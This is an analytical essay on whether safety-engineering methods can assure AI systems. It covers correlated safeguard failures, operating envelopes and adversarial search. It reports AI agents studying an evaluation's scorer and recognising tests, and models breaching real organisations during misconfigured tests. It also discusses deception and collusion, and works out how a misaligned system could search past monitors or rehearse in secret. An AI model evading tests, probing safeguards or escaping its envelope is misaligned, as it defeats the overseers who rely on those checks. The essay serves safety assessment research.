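*p* ≈ 3/(*u* × *n*)

Suppose a system passes three billion tests but recognises 90% of them as tests. The upper limit on its failure rate is then one in 100 million instead of one in a billion. If it recognises every test, the results give no useful limit. The share of tests a system recognises is difficult to measure because the system may notice a test without mentioning it.

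The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that current systems think about how people are testing them. METR's investigators concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This doesn't show how often other systems recognise tests, and these agents behaved worse in a test rather than better.

A test can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as hide it. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal, whose authors disclaim any special expertise in AI, points out that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its commercial products, and that the agents had impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets. The failure rate in such a test might be far higher than in ordinary use. But a developer can't assume that its tests overstate the danger.

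Wu and Hilton suggest a way around evaluation awareness. Researchers could define a set of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to anything the system might meet in use. They could then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across the set, including in situations the system would take to be real. But those situations might make up a tiny share of the set, so the estimate would have to be reliable at extremely small probabilities, where existing methods are weakest.

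### Probabilities of extinction as evidence

Public arguments about AI often rely on estimates of the chance that it will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject these estimates as a basis for government action. They published the essay in 2024 and reposted it more than two years later, saying that newer estimates were no more rigorous.

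Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted model. This works for asteroid impacts because astronomers understand the physics and have records of past impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't impose burdensome restrictions based on judgements that reasonable people can reject.

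Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers may mistake a guess for the result of a tested method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects experts' forecasts about AI.

The best answer to them is that governments must decide what to do even when nobody can calculate the risk. A government that leaves AI unregulated because the estimates are poor is in effect treating the risk as small, and it has no validated model to support that either. Safety regulators usually handle such uncertainty by making the operator produce the evidence, as the US Navy does with its submarines. Littlewood and Strigini add that probabilities are useful even when they only show how little reason people have for confidence.

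This answer justifies demanding evidence from developers, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction more accurate. It also requires a reason to take the hazard seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, although nobody can prove that one won't happen. Observed failures of AI systems could justify concern without establishing how likely extinction is.

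The objection applies equally to a developer who claims that the chance of extinction is one in a million. It is therefore a bigger problem for the engineering reply than for the impossibility argument, which doesn't rely on any estimate.

### Checking forecasts against use

The most useful evidence would come from developers who forecast rare failures before releasing a model and then counted them. A developer might predict that its model will help with a certain kind of crime in one conversation in 10 million. If that is right, it should find about 100 cases in a billion conversations. If it found 80 or 130, the forecast would look accurate. If it found 5,000, nobody should trust the same method for rarer and more serious failures.

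OpenAI's Deployment Simulation could form part of such a check. According to Eshra and colleagues, it estimates how often undesirable behaviour occurs in conversations like those in real use, but loses precision when the behaviour is very rare. A developer could combine it with the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues use, and publish both the forecast and the later count.

Counting failures would be hard. If an automatic detector wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms in a billion conversations, and people would have to find the 100 real cases among them. The detector might also miss failures that a system had tried to hide. Ten good forecasts out of ten would justify only 11-in-12 confidence in the next one under the formula for development processes, or less if the next model were very different.

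Developers can't check a forecast of extinction this way, but they could check forecasts of lesser events that might lead to it, such as a system trying to disable its monitor, the monitor failing to detect this, and the operators failing to stop the system in time. They could then combine the probabilities as engineers do in a fault tree, provided they knew how much more likely each failure became once the others had happened.

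## Whether layers of protection fail independently

A developer who cannot show that any one safeguard is reliable enough can use several, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) suggest that AI safety researchers increasingly favour it. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. They also quote the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs.

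The attraction is easy to see from their example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is:

(1/10)^10 = 1/10,000,000,000

Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only once in ten billion times, provided their failures are independent. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

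In 1961, an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recounts that this bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. The three mechanisms did not fail independently, because the same accident disabled them all. If each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, an engineer who assumed independence would have put the chance of losing all three at one in a million.

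### How engineers allow for shared causes

Nuclear engineers don't assume that their layers are independent. The simplest correction that the NRC describes is the beta-factor model, which divides a layer's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause disables every layer at once. If each of two layers fails with probability *Q*, and a fraction β of those failures are shared, the chance that both fail is:

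((1 − β) × *Q*)² + β × *Q*

For two layers that each fail once in 100 times, with a tenth of failures shared, this gives:

0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081

The two layers fail together about once in 900 times, compared with once in 10,000 if they had no shared causes of failure. Nearly all of the risk comes from these shared causes, so the designer gains little by reducing failures that affect only one layer. Even if only one failure in 100 were shared, the pair would fail about twice as often as independent layers.

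More layers don't solve the problem if the same cause disables all of them. If a tenth of the failures in Dung and Mai's example came from such a cause, their ten safeguards would fail together about once in 100 times.

The NRC says that reactor operators have mostly moved to a more detailed model, in which one cause can disable some layers but not others. Suppose each of three layers fails once in 100 times. If a tenth of each layer's failures are shared with at least one other layer, and half of those shared failures involve all three, then all three fail together about once in 2,000 times. Multiplying the three probabilities would give one in a million.

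Engineers have to estimate the shared fraction from experience, and the nuclear industry has plenty. The NRC's database contains 341 common-cause failures from 1989 to 2021. In one of them, in 1998, the seal packing failed in two kinds of feedwater pump at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. One kind was driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine, which should have protected the plant from losing both to one cause.

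### Programs written by people who never met

Common causes of failure are especially troublesome in software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Engineers therefore proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same job, then running the programs together and taking a majority vote of their outputs. The combined system should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

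Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this promise in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million cases.

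Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of these failures came from mistakes that different students had made separately. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of those cases. The shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so local teaching doesn't explain them.

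One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem are difficult for everybody. This is enough to make layers fail together even when their designers have never met. Imagine that one dangerous request in 50 is so cleverly worded that any filter has only an even chance of catching it, while every filter catches all the others. Each filter misses one request in 100. Two filters both miss:

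1/50 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/200

That is 50 times the rate one would get by multiplying their separate miss rates.

Some supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. They had studied one fairly small problem and claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. They nevertheless advised engineers to wait for more evidence before using voting where lives depended on it.

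### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same problem to AI systems that write software. The 69 attempts used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-case test. In another million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases.

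Many of the programs, including some in each of the three languages, made the same error. To find the smallest circle enclosing three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Using another language or another company's agent therefore didn't guarantee a different failure.

Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419. But Ron and colleagues' figures imply that the average trio would have failed less than once in the million cases if the programs had failed independently. A majority vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

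*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 language models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, this share of the possible improvement fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

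This evidence does not prove that AI safeguards share their failures to the same extent, since deciding whether a request is dangerous is a different task from writing code. But it does make independence a poor default assumption. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) concludes from experiments on ordinary software, including Knight and Leveson's, that adding a diverse second system typically makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer.

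This is a large gain for a weak safeguard but a disappointing one for a strong safeguard. If a component fails once in 100,000 times, adding an equally reliable component that fails independently would reduce that to once in ten billion. A typical second component would reduce it to between once in a million and once in ten million.

### How seven alignment techniques overlap

Dung and Mai's main contribution is an attempt to work out which techniques for training or designing a safe AI system would fail under the same conditions. They consider seven conditions:

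- **Cost.** The technique is so expensive, or makes the system so much less useful, that developers don't use it.
- **Capability.** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- **Deception.** Early in training, a system starts pretending to share its developers' aims.
- **Collusion.** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
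- **Judging.** Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation.** A system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | What would defeat it, according to Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. | Everything except cost and collusion |
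| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers, following written principles. | Everything except cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which learns to outperform its supervisor. | Everything except cost |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. | Everything except deception, with cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal signals linked to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them. | Deception and generalisation |
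| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. | Cost, with capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task into easy ones for weaker models, and developers train a stronger model on the combined result. | Cost and generalisation |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three cheapest ways of supervising a model, and also the most alike. Dung and Mai explain that all three depend on the same basic training process and on someone being able to judge a model's answers. Every condition that defeats human feedback also defeats the other two, so on this analysis a developer who adds either of them gains no protection in the cases where human feedback fails.

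They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering. Debate should expose a deceptive system, and representation engineering should still work in most cases where debate fails. They recommend research on adding debate to the usual training process, because nobody has shown that this works in a leading model. They also want public money for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since competing companies are unlikely to pay for them. Generalisation also needs attention, because it threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

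Their table and text disagree in several places. In the table, they mark the effect of capability on Scientist AI as unclear, but in the text they write that it is a way for the technique to fail. They mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write that it may be prone to both. They also call generalisation a key weakness of representation engineering, but later, in their conclusions, describe deception as the only one.

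Dung and Mai's table and text differ on iterated amplification, and this affects their advice. They recommend it partly because it and Scientist AI have the fewest weaknesses, but it has two in the table, the same number as representation engineering, and four in the text. The case for combining debate with representation engineering still holds, because they claim only that the pair would prevent almost all of the failures.

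Dung and Mai describe their work as exploratory. It is entirely theoretical and gives no probabilities. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception may still fail on different occasions. The techniques may also be hard to combine, because debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, while developers now mostly teach these in separate stages.

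The analysis also leaves out monitoring, safety tests and rules about who may use a system. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work differently from training methods. Their results are therefore a good reason to distrust a stack of similar training methods, but a much weaker reason to distrust a developer who also monitors the finished system and limits what it can reach.

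### Choosing layers that differ

When layers overlap, a worse safeguard can be the better purchase. Imagine a developer whose filter misses one dangerous request in 100. She could add a second filter that is just as good but shares half its failures with the first, in which case both would miss about one request in 200. A cruder check that misses one in 20, but for unrelated reasons, would bring the joint rate down to one in 2,000:

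1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

Dung and Mai similarly advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in unusual ways, even over techniques that fail less often.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest making machine-learning components differ by using, for example, separate training data, different kinds of model and different software tools. They also want the people who test a system to be independent of those who build it. The nuclear industry's standard for risk assessment lists similar links between components, such as a common manufacturer, environment or maintenance routine. The NRC cautions that components from different manufacturers can still share a design. This caution also applies to language models from two companies that trained them on much the same text.

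A layer that contains no AI should share fewer weaknesses with layers that use AI. A system with no network connection can't send a file abroad, even if it persuades its monitor that the file is harmless. But the same technician may be responsible for both the monitor and the network, and her mistakes could make both fail, which is the kind of bottleneck that worries Cappelen and colleagues. Attackers make shared weaknesses more dangerous because they look for whatever gets past every layer, and a misaligned system might do the same.

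A developer can also lose diversity between layers after achieving it. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that detected attacks on a computer network, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of about 170,000 test cases, the retrained version got 784 wrong that the original had got right. If another safeguard had depended on the original to catch those cases, both layers would have missed them after the update. A developer who updates one layer therefore has to retest the whole set of layers.

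### Measuring the overlap

A developer can measure how much two layers overlap by giving both the same inputs. In normal use the second layer may never see a request that the first has blocked, so she has to run them side by side and record every mistake. If one layer misses *F*₁ of *T* dangerous requests and the other misses *F*₂, the number that both would miss by chance is the one Nogueira and colleagues use for programs:

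*F*₁ × *F*₂ / *T*

If two layers each miss 1,000 of 100,000 dangerous requests and fail independently, about ten requests should get past both. If a tenth of their failures were shared, the number would be about 108, which would be easy to notice. Nogueira and colleagues also divide the improvement that several programs achieve by the improvement they would achieve if they failed independently. A developer could publish the same ratio for her safeguards, so that outsiders could see how much the extra layers helped.

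The measured overlap may change as the layers improve. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing catches the mistakes found in only one program and misses the ones that programs share. For example, one layer might miss 1,000 requests, 100 of which the other layer also misses. If the developer fixes 800 of the unshared misses, the shared portion of the first layer's misses rises from 10% to 50%. That layer now misses a fifth as many requests as before, but the two layers together still miss the same 100.

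Measurement also becomes impractical when the claimed probability of failure is very small, just as it does for a single system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. A developer can't avoid the testing problem by replacing one extremely reliable safeguard with several ordinary ones, because she then has to show that they fail independently.

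She can still make a more modest claim without assuming independence, because the experiment with 100,000 requests would support a joint failure rate of about one in 900 for requests like those in the test. To support a much lower rate, developers would need something like the nuclear industry's shared record of failures. They would have to record which safeguard failed and whether the others would have caught the same problem, even when one of them did and nobody was harmed.

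## Whether a general-purpose system can be kept within tested conditions

An airliner's flight manual sets out its operating envelope, giving the highest permitted speed, altitude and weight. The crew must stay within these limits even if the aircraft would probably survive slightly exceeding them. On many modern airliners, flight computers also stop a pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. If the computers lose the sensor readings they need, they switch to a simpler mode that leaves more to the pilot.

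Defenders of the engineering reply hope to do the same for AI. They can point to driverless taxis, which work within such limits and have a good safety record. The limits of a general-purpose agent are much harder to define.

### How an operating envelope works

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out a procedure for machines that make decisions without direct human control. In outline, a developer has to:

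1. describe the conditions in which the machine will work on its own;
2. show that it is safe enough in those conditions;
3. show that it can tell when it is leaving them;
4. choose what it will do then, and show that this keeps the risk low.

The description covers more than places and weather. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* divides it into the things a machine may have to interact with, the tasks it can do without help, and how it should do them. For a driverless taxi, these might include cyclists, changing lanes, and how to pick up a passenger on a busy street.

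Hawkins and colleagues accept that no machine will recognise its limits perfectly. A car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways has to detect when a diversion takes it onto a minor road. A limit on rainfall is useless unless the car can measure rain, so one car in their examples uses the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit, so the error is on the safe side. Similarly, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit. The margin allows for slow or inaccurate sensors, but it also keeps the drone on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely.

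The range of conditions in which a system works reliably can have gaps. A program that finds tumours in scans may be reliable for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data covered those ages, but unreliable for those in between.

When a machine reaches its limit, a simpler fallback takes over. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the earth and wait for commands. A submersible that goes too deep can rise. The fallback doesn't have to finish the job, so engineers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly. They can rely less on the complicated part of the machine, provided the fallback and the monitor that triggers it both work.

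The monitor may not work. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart that had a laser sensor to detect obstacles in its camera's blind spot. In the laboratory, the sensor sometimes missed these obstacles or misjudged their distance, which had never happened in the simulator. The cart also had trouble recognising a picture of a car on a large white panel, often classifying the panel as a bed. Nobody had thought to list blank space around a car as a condition that mattered.

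Handing control to a person is a popular fallback, but it often works poorly. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an autonomous car. At 60 miles an hour, the car travels more than half a mile in that time. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose their skills without practice. The machine is also most likely to hand over control in a difficult or unusual situation. Sometimes a supervisor who doesn't understand what the machine is doing takes over when it is acting correctly and makes matters worse.

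### The evidence from driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities, and its record is the best evidence that a developer can make a learned system good enough within a limited set of operating conditions. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. The researchers took their human baseline from police crash reports and state records of how far people drive. They sorted the crashes into 11 types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An earlier comparison by the same group, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

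Waymo now applies the same methods on its website to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Someone suffered a serious injury or died | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These newer figures come from Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Insurance claims also support the figures. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. Understanding AI reviewed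 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes, and the one most clearly the company's fault was arguably a crash in which a wheel had come off.

These driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do in the same places, even though nobody proved in advance that the cars were safe or could list every way their software might fail. Anyone who claims that learned systems can never be safe enough for work that puts lives at risk has to explain this record.

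That record covers one company's cars, though. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a driving system whose code is public, in simulation and on a track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

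The comparison also provides little evidence about what would happen outside the tested conditions. Waymo's baseline excludes freeways and covers only cities with no appreciable snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Within those limits, the baseline includes all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

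The evidence on deaths is the weakest because deaths are so rare. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a warning that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply only about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would barely show that the taxis match human drivers. Showing that they cause a tenth as many deaths would take about 2.5 billion miles without one, some nine times the present total.

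Waymo says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and treats the crash figures as a check afterwards. The figures still matter a great deal to the engineering reply, because they show that the company's judgements before release have been good so far, at least about ordinary crashes.

### What the envelope of a general-purpose agent would be

Driverless cars have one task, driving on roads. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without such limits, assessors have nothing definite to assess. Both the likelihood and the severity of a harm depend on what people use a system for. A model that invents a number does little harm in a short story but may kill someone in a hospital. When developers test a general model's overall honesty or fairness without specifying where it will be used,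 they can't use the results to estimate risk. Khlaaf calls assessing such models "intractable" because they have so many possible uses.

She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. She therefore recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and offers a scheme for describing those uses. The scheme covers the field of application (17 options, from conservation to defence), the people involved (eight kinds), the parts of the system through which harm could come (six kinds), the groups whose legal protection is at stake and the assets that need protecting. The first three headings alone allow 17 × 8 × 6 = 816 combinations. Many would be irrelevant to any given product, but a developer who claims that a model is safe for everything has to know which ones matter.

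Khlaaf thinks it unproductive to assume that someone must first evaluate general models for every conceivable task, and she doesn't conclude that such models can never be safe. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can assess it for that use alone, and the engineering reply works fairly well in that case.

A safety assessment covers a particular use, but a customer can put a general-purpose model to many others. Someone who bought it to translate letters can ask it the next day to manage her investments, and it will usually try. Terms of service might forbid this, but they provide no way to tell when it happens. Keeping the system within tested conditions requires a monitor that detects when it leaves them and a fallback that then takes over.

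Both are hard to build for an agent that carries out long tasks. A car can measure rain, but no instrument can measure whether a request differs in some important way from everything in the tests. The goals are also vague. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that people driving from York to London fill in the details as they go, and that developers of autonomous systems hand these decisions to a machine. Someone who tells an agent to organise a cheap family holiday has not said whether it may cancel a dental appointment, open a credit account or share the children's passport numbers. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that a complete description of an open environment may be impossible even for machines that only move around in the physical world.

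A chatbot's fallback can be to decline to answer, which is usually harmless. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts between systems may leave them in a worse state than if it had continued. Handing over to a person also takes time, and an agent can take many actions in 35 seconds.

A more promising option is for developers to limit what an agent can reach. It might be allowed to read one folder and spend up to £50, but not to contact anyone outside the company. These limits hold whatever the task is, and ordinary software can enforce them without understanding what the agent is trying to do. They are still an operating envelope, but one defined by the agent's powers rather than by the situations it might meet. This approach works best when the agent needs few powers. An agent that can send emails can do harm through what it writes, and limits on its access won't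 prevent that.

### Building narrow systems instead

Yampolskiy proposes giving up general systems and keeping narrow ones. In his interview on The Great Simplification, he described a tool that books flights. Its makers know roughly what can go wrong and can test, for example, that it never books a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. He sees no way to do this for a system that can discover new physics, because nobody can write tests for inventions that nobody has imagined. He would therefore have developers train each model for a single problem, for a person to use as a tool, instead of training models on all available data to make them as capable as possible.

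A safety engineer should find this part of Yampolskiy's case the easiest to accept, because he is asking developers to define the operating envelope first and then build a system that fits it. Waymo's taxis are a narrow system in this sense, so he can cite their record as readily as his opponents can. That record supports good-enough safety for systems with a stated job, but it isn't evidence either way about systems without one.

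Narrowing a system's purpose doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. The golf cart had a very narrow purpose and still mistook a car for a bed. A narrow tool can also be misused. A model that helps chemists find medicines might help someone else find poisons, and testing whether its answers are correct won't reveal that danger.

The larger difficulty is economic. A company that wants help with a thousand different tasks would need a thousand narrow tools, each with its own risk assessment, when a single general model would handle most of the tasks. Yampolskiy says that not building something is easy because it requires no effort. That is true for a single developer, but he admits that any company that stops expects its rivals to continue, and he wants the United States and China to make them all stop together. Khlaaf's approach requires less, because developers could keep the general model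 and restrict its use to purposes that someone has assessed, as long as something stronger than a contract enforces the restriction.

### Tests with the boundary in the wrong place

Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed in 2026 that models had crossed that boundary, entering the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the earliest incident dated from April. Mythos 5 produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

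In an evaluation of this kind, developers ask a model to attack practice targets to find out how dangerous it is. They assume that anything the model can reach is part of the test. That assumption was false here because people had set up the tests wrongly, and the models could reach real organisations. In Hawkins and colleagues' terms, the models were working autonomously outside their envelope, and no monitor or fallback stopped them before they got into those organisations' systems.

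One can read this as an ordinary mistake. People misconfigure computers every day, and engineers know what to do about it. They can have a second person check the test setup, try to cross the boundary with a harmless signal before each run, and carry out the riskiest tests on machines with no outside connection. None of this requires a theory of machine intelligence. The companies found out what had happened and disclosed it, so other developers can learn from it, which is how aviation improved.

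The more worrying reading starts from what the same mistake would have cost a few years earlier. A weak model that could reach a real company's network by accident would have achieved nothing there. Suppose that developers set up one test in 1,000 wrongly, and that a weak model breaks into something real in one out of 100 such cases. A break-in then happens once in 100,000 tests:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

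If a stronger model succeeds in half of such cases, the developers get a break-in once in 2,000 tests, although they are exactly as careful as before:

1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1/2,000

They would have to make 50 times fewer mistakes to keep the risk the same. A developer that runs more tests as its models improve has to make even fewer.

Both readings can be right, because the first concerns what caused the incidents and the second concerns the harm they did. The second matters more for general-purpose agents. When a driverless car leaves its tested conditions, the harm is roughly that of a car crash, however good the software becomes, but the harm from a general agent depends on its capabilities, which developers keep increasing. Developers also can't rely on the agent to notice that it has left tested conditions, since a model told to attack a practice target may have no sure way of recognising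 a real one.

Engineers can reduce configuration errors, and a 50-fold improvement is conceivable in an industry that has only begun to count them. But the improvement has to come before the next increase in capability, and the calculation assumes that the agent finds a gap by chance. The attack on Hugging Face the same summer gave developers reason to doubt that this is always the case.

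## Whether a system that searches for weaknesses defeats the comparison

Engineers can rely on a pump's failure rate partly because its failures aren't timed to do the most harm. A misaligned AI system might wait for the worst moment to fail, or try one thing after another until a safeguard failed. Pérez-Acle's random programs seldom fooled a reasonably long test, while those he generated to fool a checker did so repeatedly. Similarly, an AI system that searches for weaknesses could defeat safeguards more often than one that finds them by chance.

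### One situation in a million

Suppose a safeguard works in every situation except one in a million. The chance that it fails depends on how the AI system gets into that situation.

| What the system does | Chance that the safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Meets one situation at random | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Tries a million situations, each picked at random | About 63% |
| Works through all the situations without repeating any | Certain, after about 500,000 tries on average |
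| Uses clues to narrow the search to 1,000 situations, including the bad one | Certain, after about 500 tries on average |
| Knows the bad situation and can bring it about | Certain, on the first try |

The 63% is the chance that a million independent tries don't all miss:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

The safeguard is the same in every row, yet a developer could measure the one-in-a-million rate perfectly and still learn nothing about the last row. Software can also make a million tries quickly. An agent that makes one try a second needs less than 12 days, and 1,000 agents sharing the work need about 17 minutes.

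But every try is also a chance to get caught. Suppose each one carries a 1% chance that somebody notices and shuts the system down. The system can then expect about 100 tries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success. Its chance of succeeding before anyone detects it is:

1/1,000,000 ÷ (1/1,000,000 + 1/100) ≈ 1/10,000

This is a remarkable result for a detector that misses 99 tries out of 100. Defenders of the engineering reply can fairly say that a search needs a great many tries to succeed, while the people watching need to notice only one. The calculation does assume several things, however:

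- **Shutdown works.** Noticing a try is useless if nobody can stop the system, or if nobody is willing to.
- **The system can't practise in secret.** If it can rehearse on a copy of the safeguard, or find the weakness by reading the code, it may need only one visible try.
- **Shutdown ends the search.** If developers run 1,000 separate searches, and catching one doesn't stop the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is nearly 10%.
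- **The system has no useful clues.** If it guesses well enough that one try in 1,000 works, its chance of getting through before detection rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11.
- **Detection is equally likely on every try.** A burglar who is good with locks is probably also quiet.

The clues matter most because they can make a search a thousand times more dangerous even if the safeguard stays the same, and a more capable system will presumably be better at finding them.

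### Attackers who read the assessment

The US government has already tried to use engineers' methods against intelligent opponents. In 2006 its Department of Homeland Security completed a first assessment of the risk of bioterrorism, based on estimated probabilities. The National Research Council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found that mathematical mistakes had corrupted the results and that the models were far more detailed than the data could support. The committee also had a more basic objection, that the assessment's approach to modelling terrorists' behaviour failed to treat them as intelligent adversaries.

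The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt every recommendation that was credible, substantiated and actionable, which left it some room. Other analysts defended probabilistic methods. In 2010 Ezell and colleagues argued that a probability always depends on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism is no different from earthquakes in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that it is very different, because an attacker also knows things and acts on them. They criticised this formula in particular:

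risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × harm if it succeeds

In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably wouldn't work, so he picks the third. The ranking turns out wrong because the experts published it. A different attacker might choose whichever attack the experts think most likely to succeed, and then any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

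The formula also fails when an intruder can wait for the right moment. An intruder might have a 1% chance of getting into a building on most days, but a 90% chance on the one day in 100 when the guards are short-staffed. Picking a day at random would succeed about 2% of the time, while waiting for a short-staffed day would succeed 90% of the time. The building's average record would not show this difference.

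Data on past attacks can mislead too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so A looks like the bigger threat. But elite attackers carried out nearly all the A attacks and hardly any of the B attacks. Elite attackers succeed more often with B (91% compared with 50%), and so do ordinary ones (10% compared with 5%). A defender who strengthened defences against A would push both groups towards B, which works better for them.

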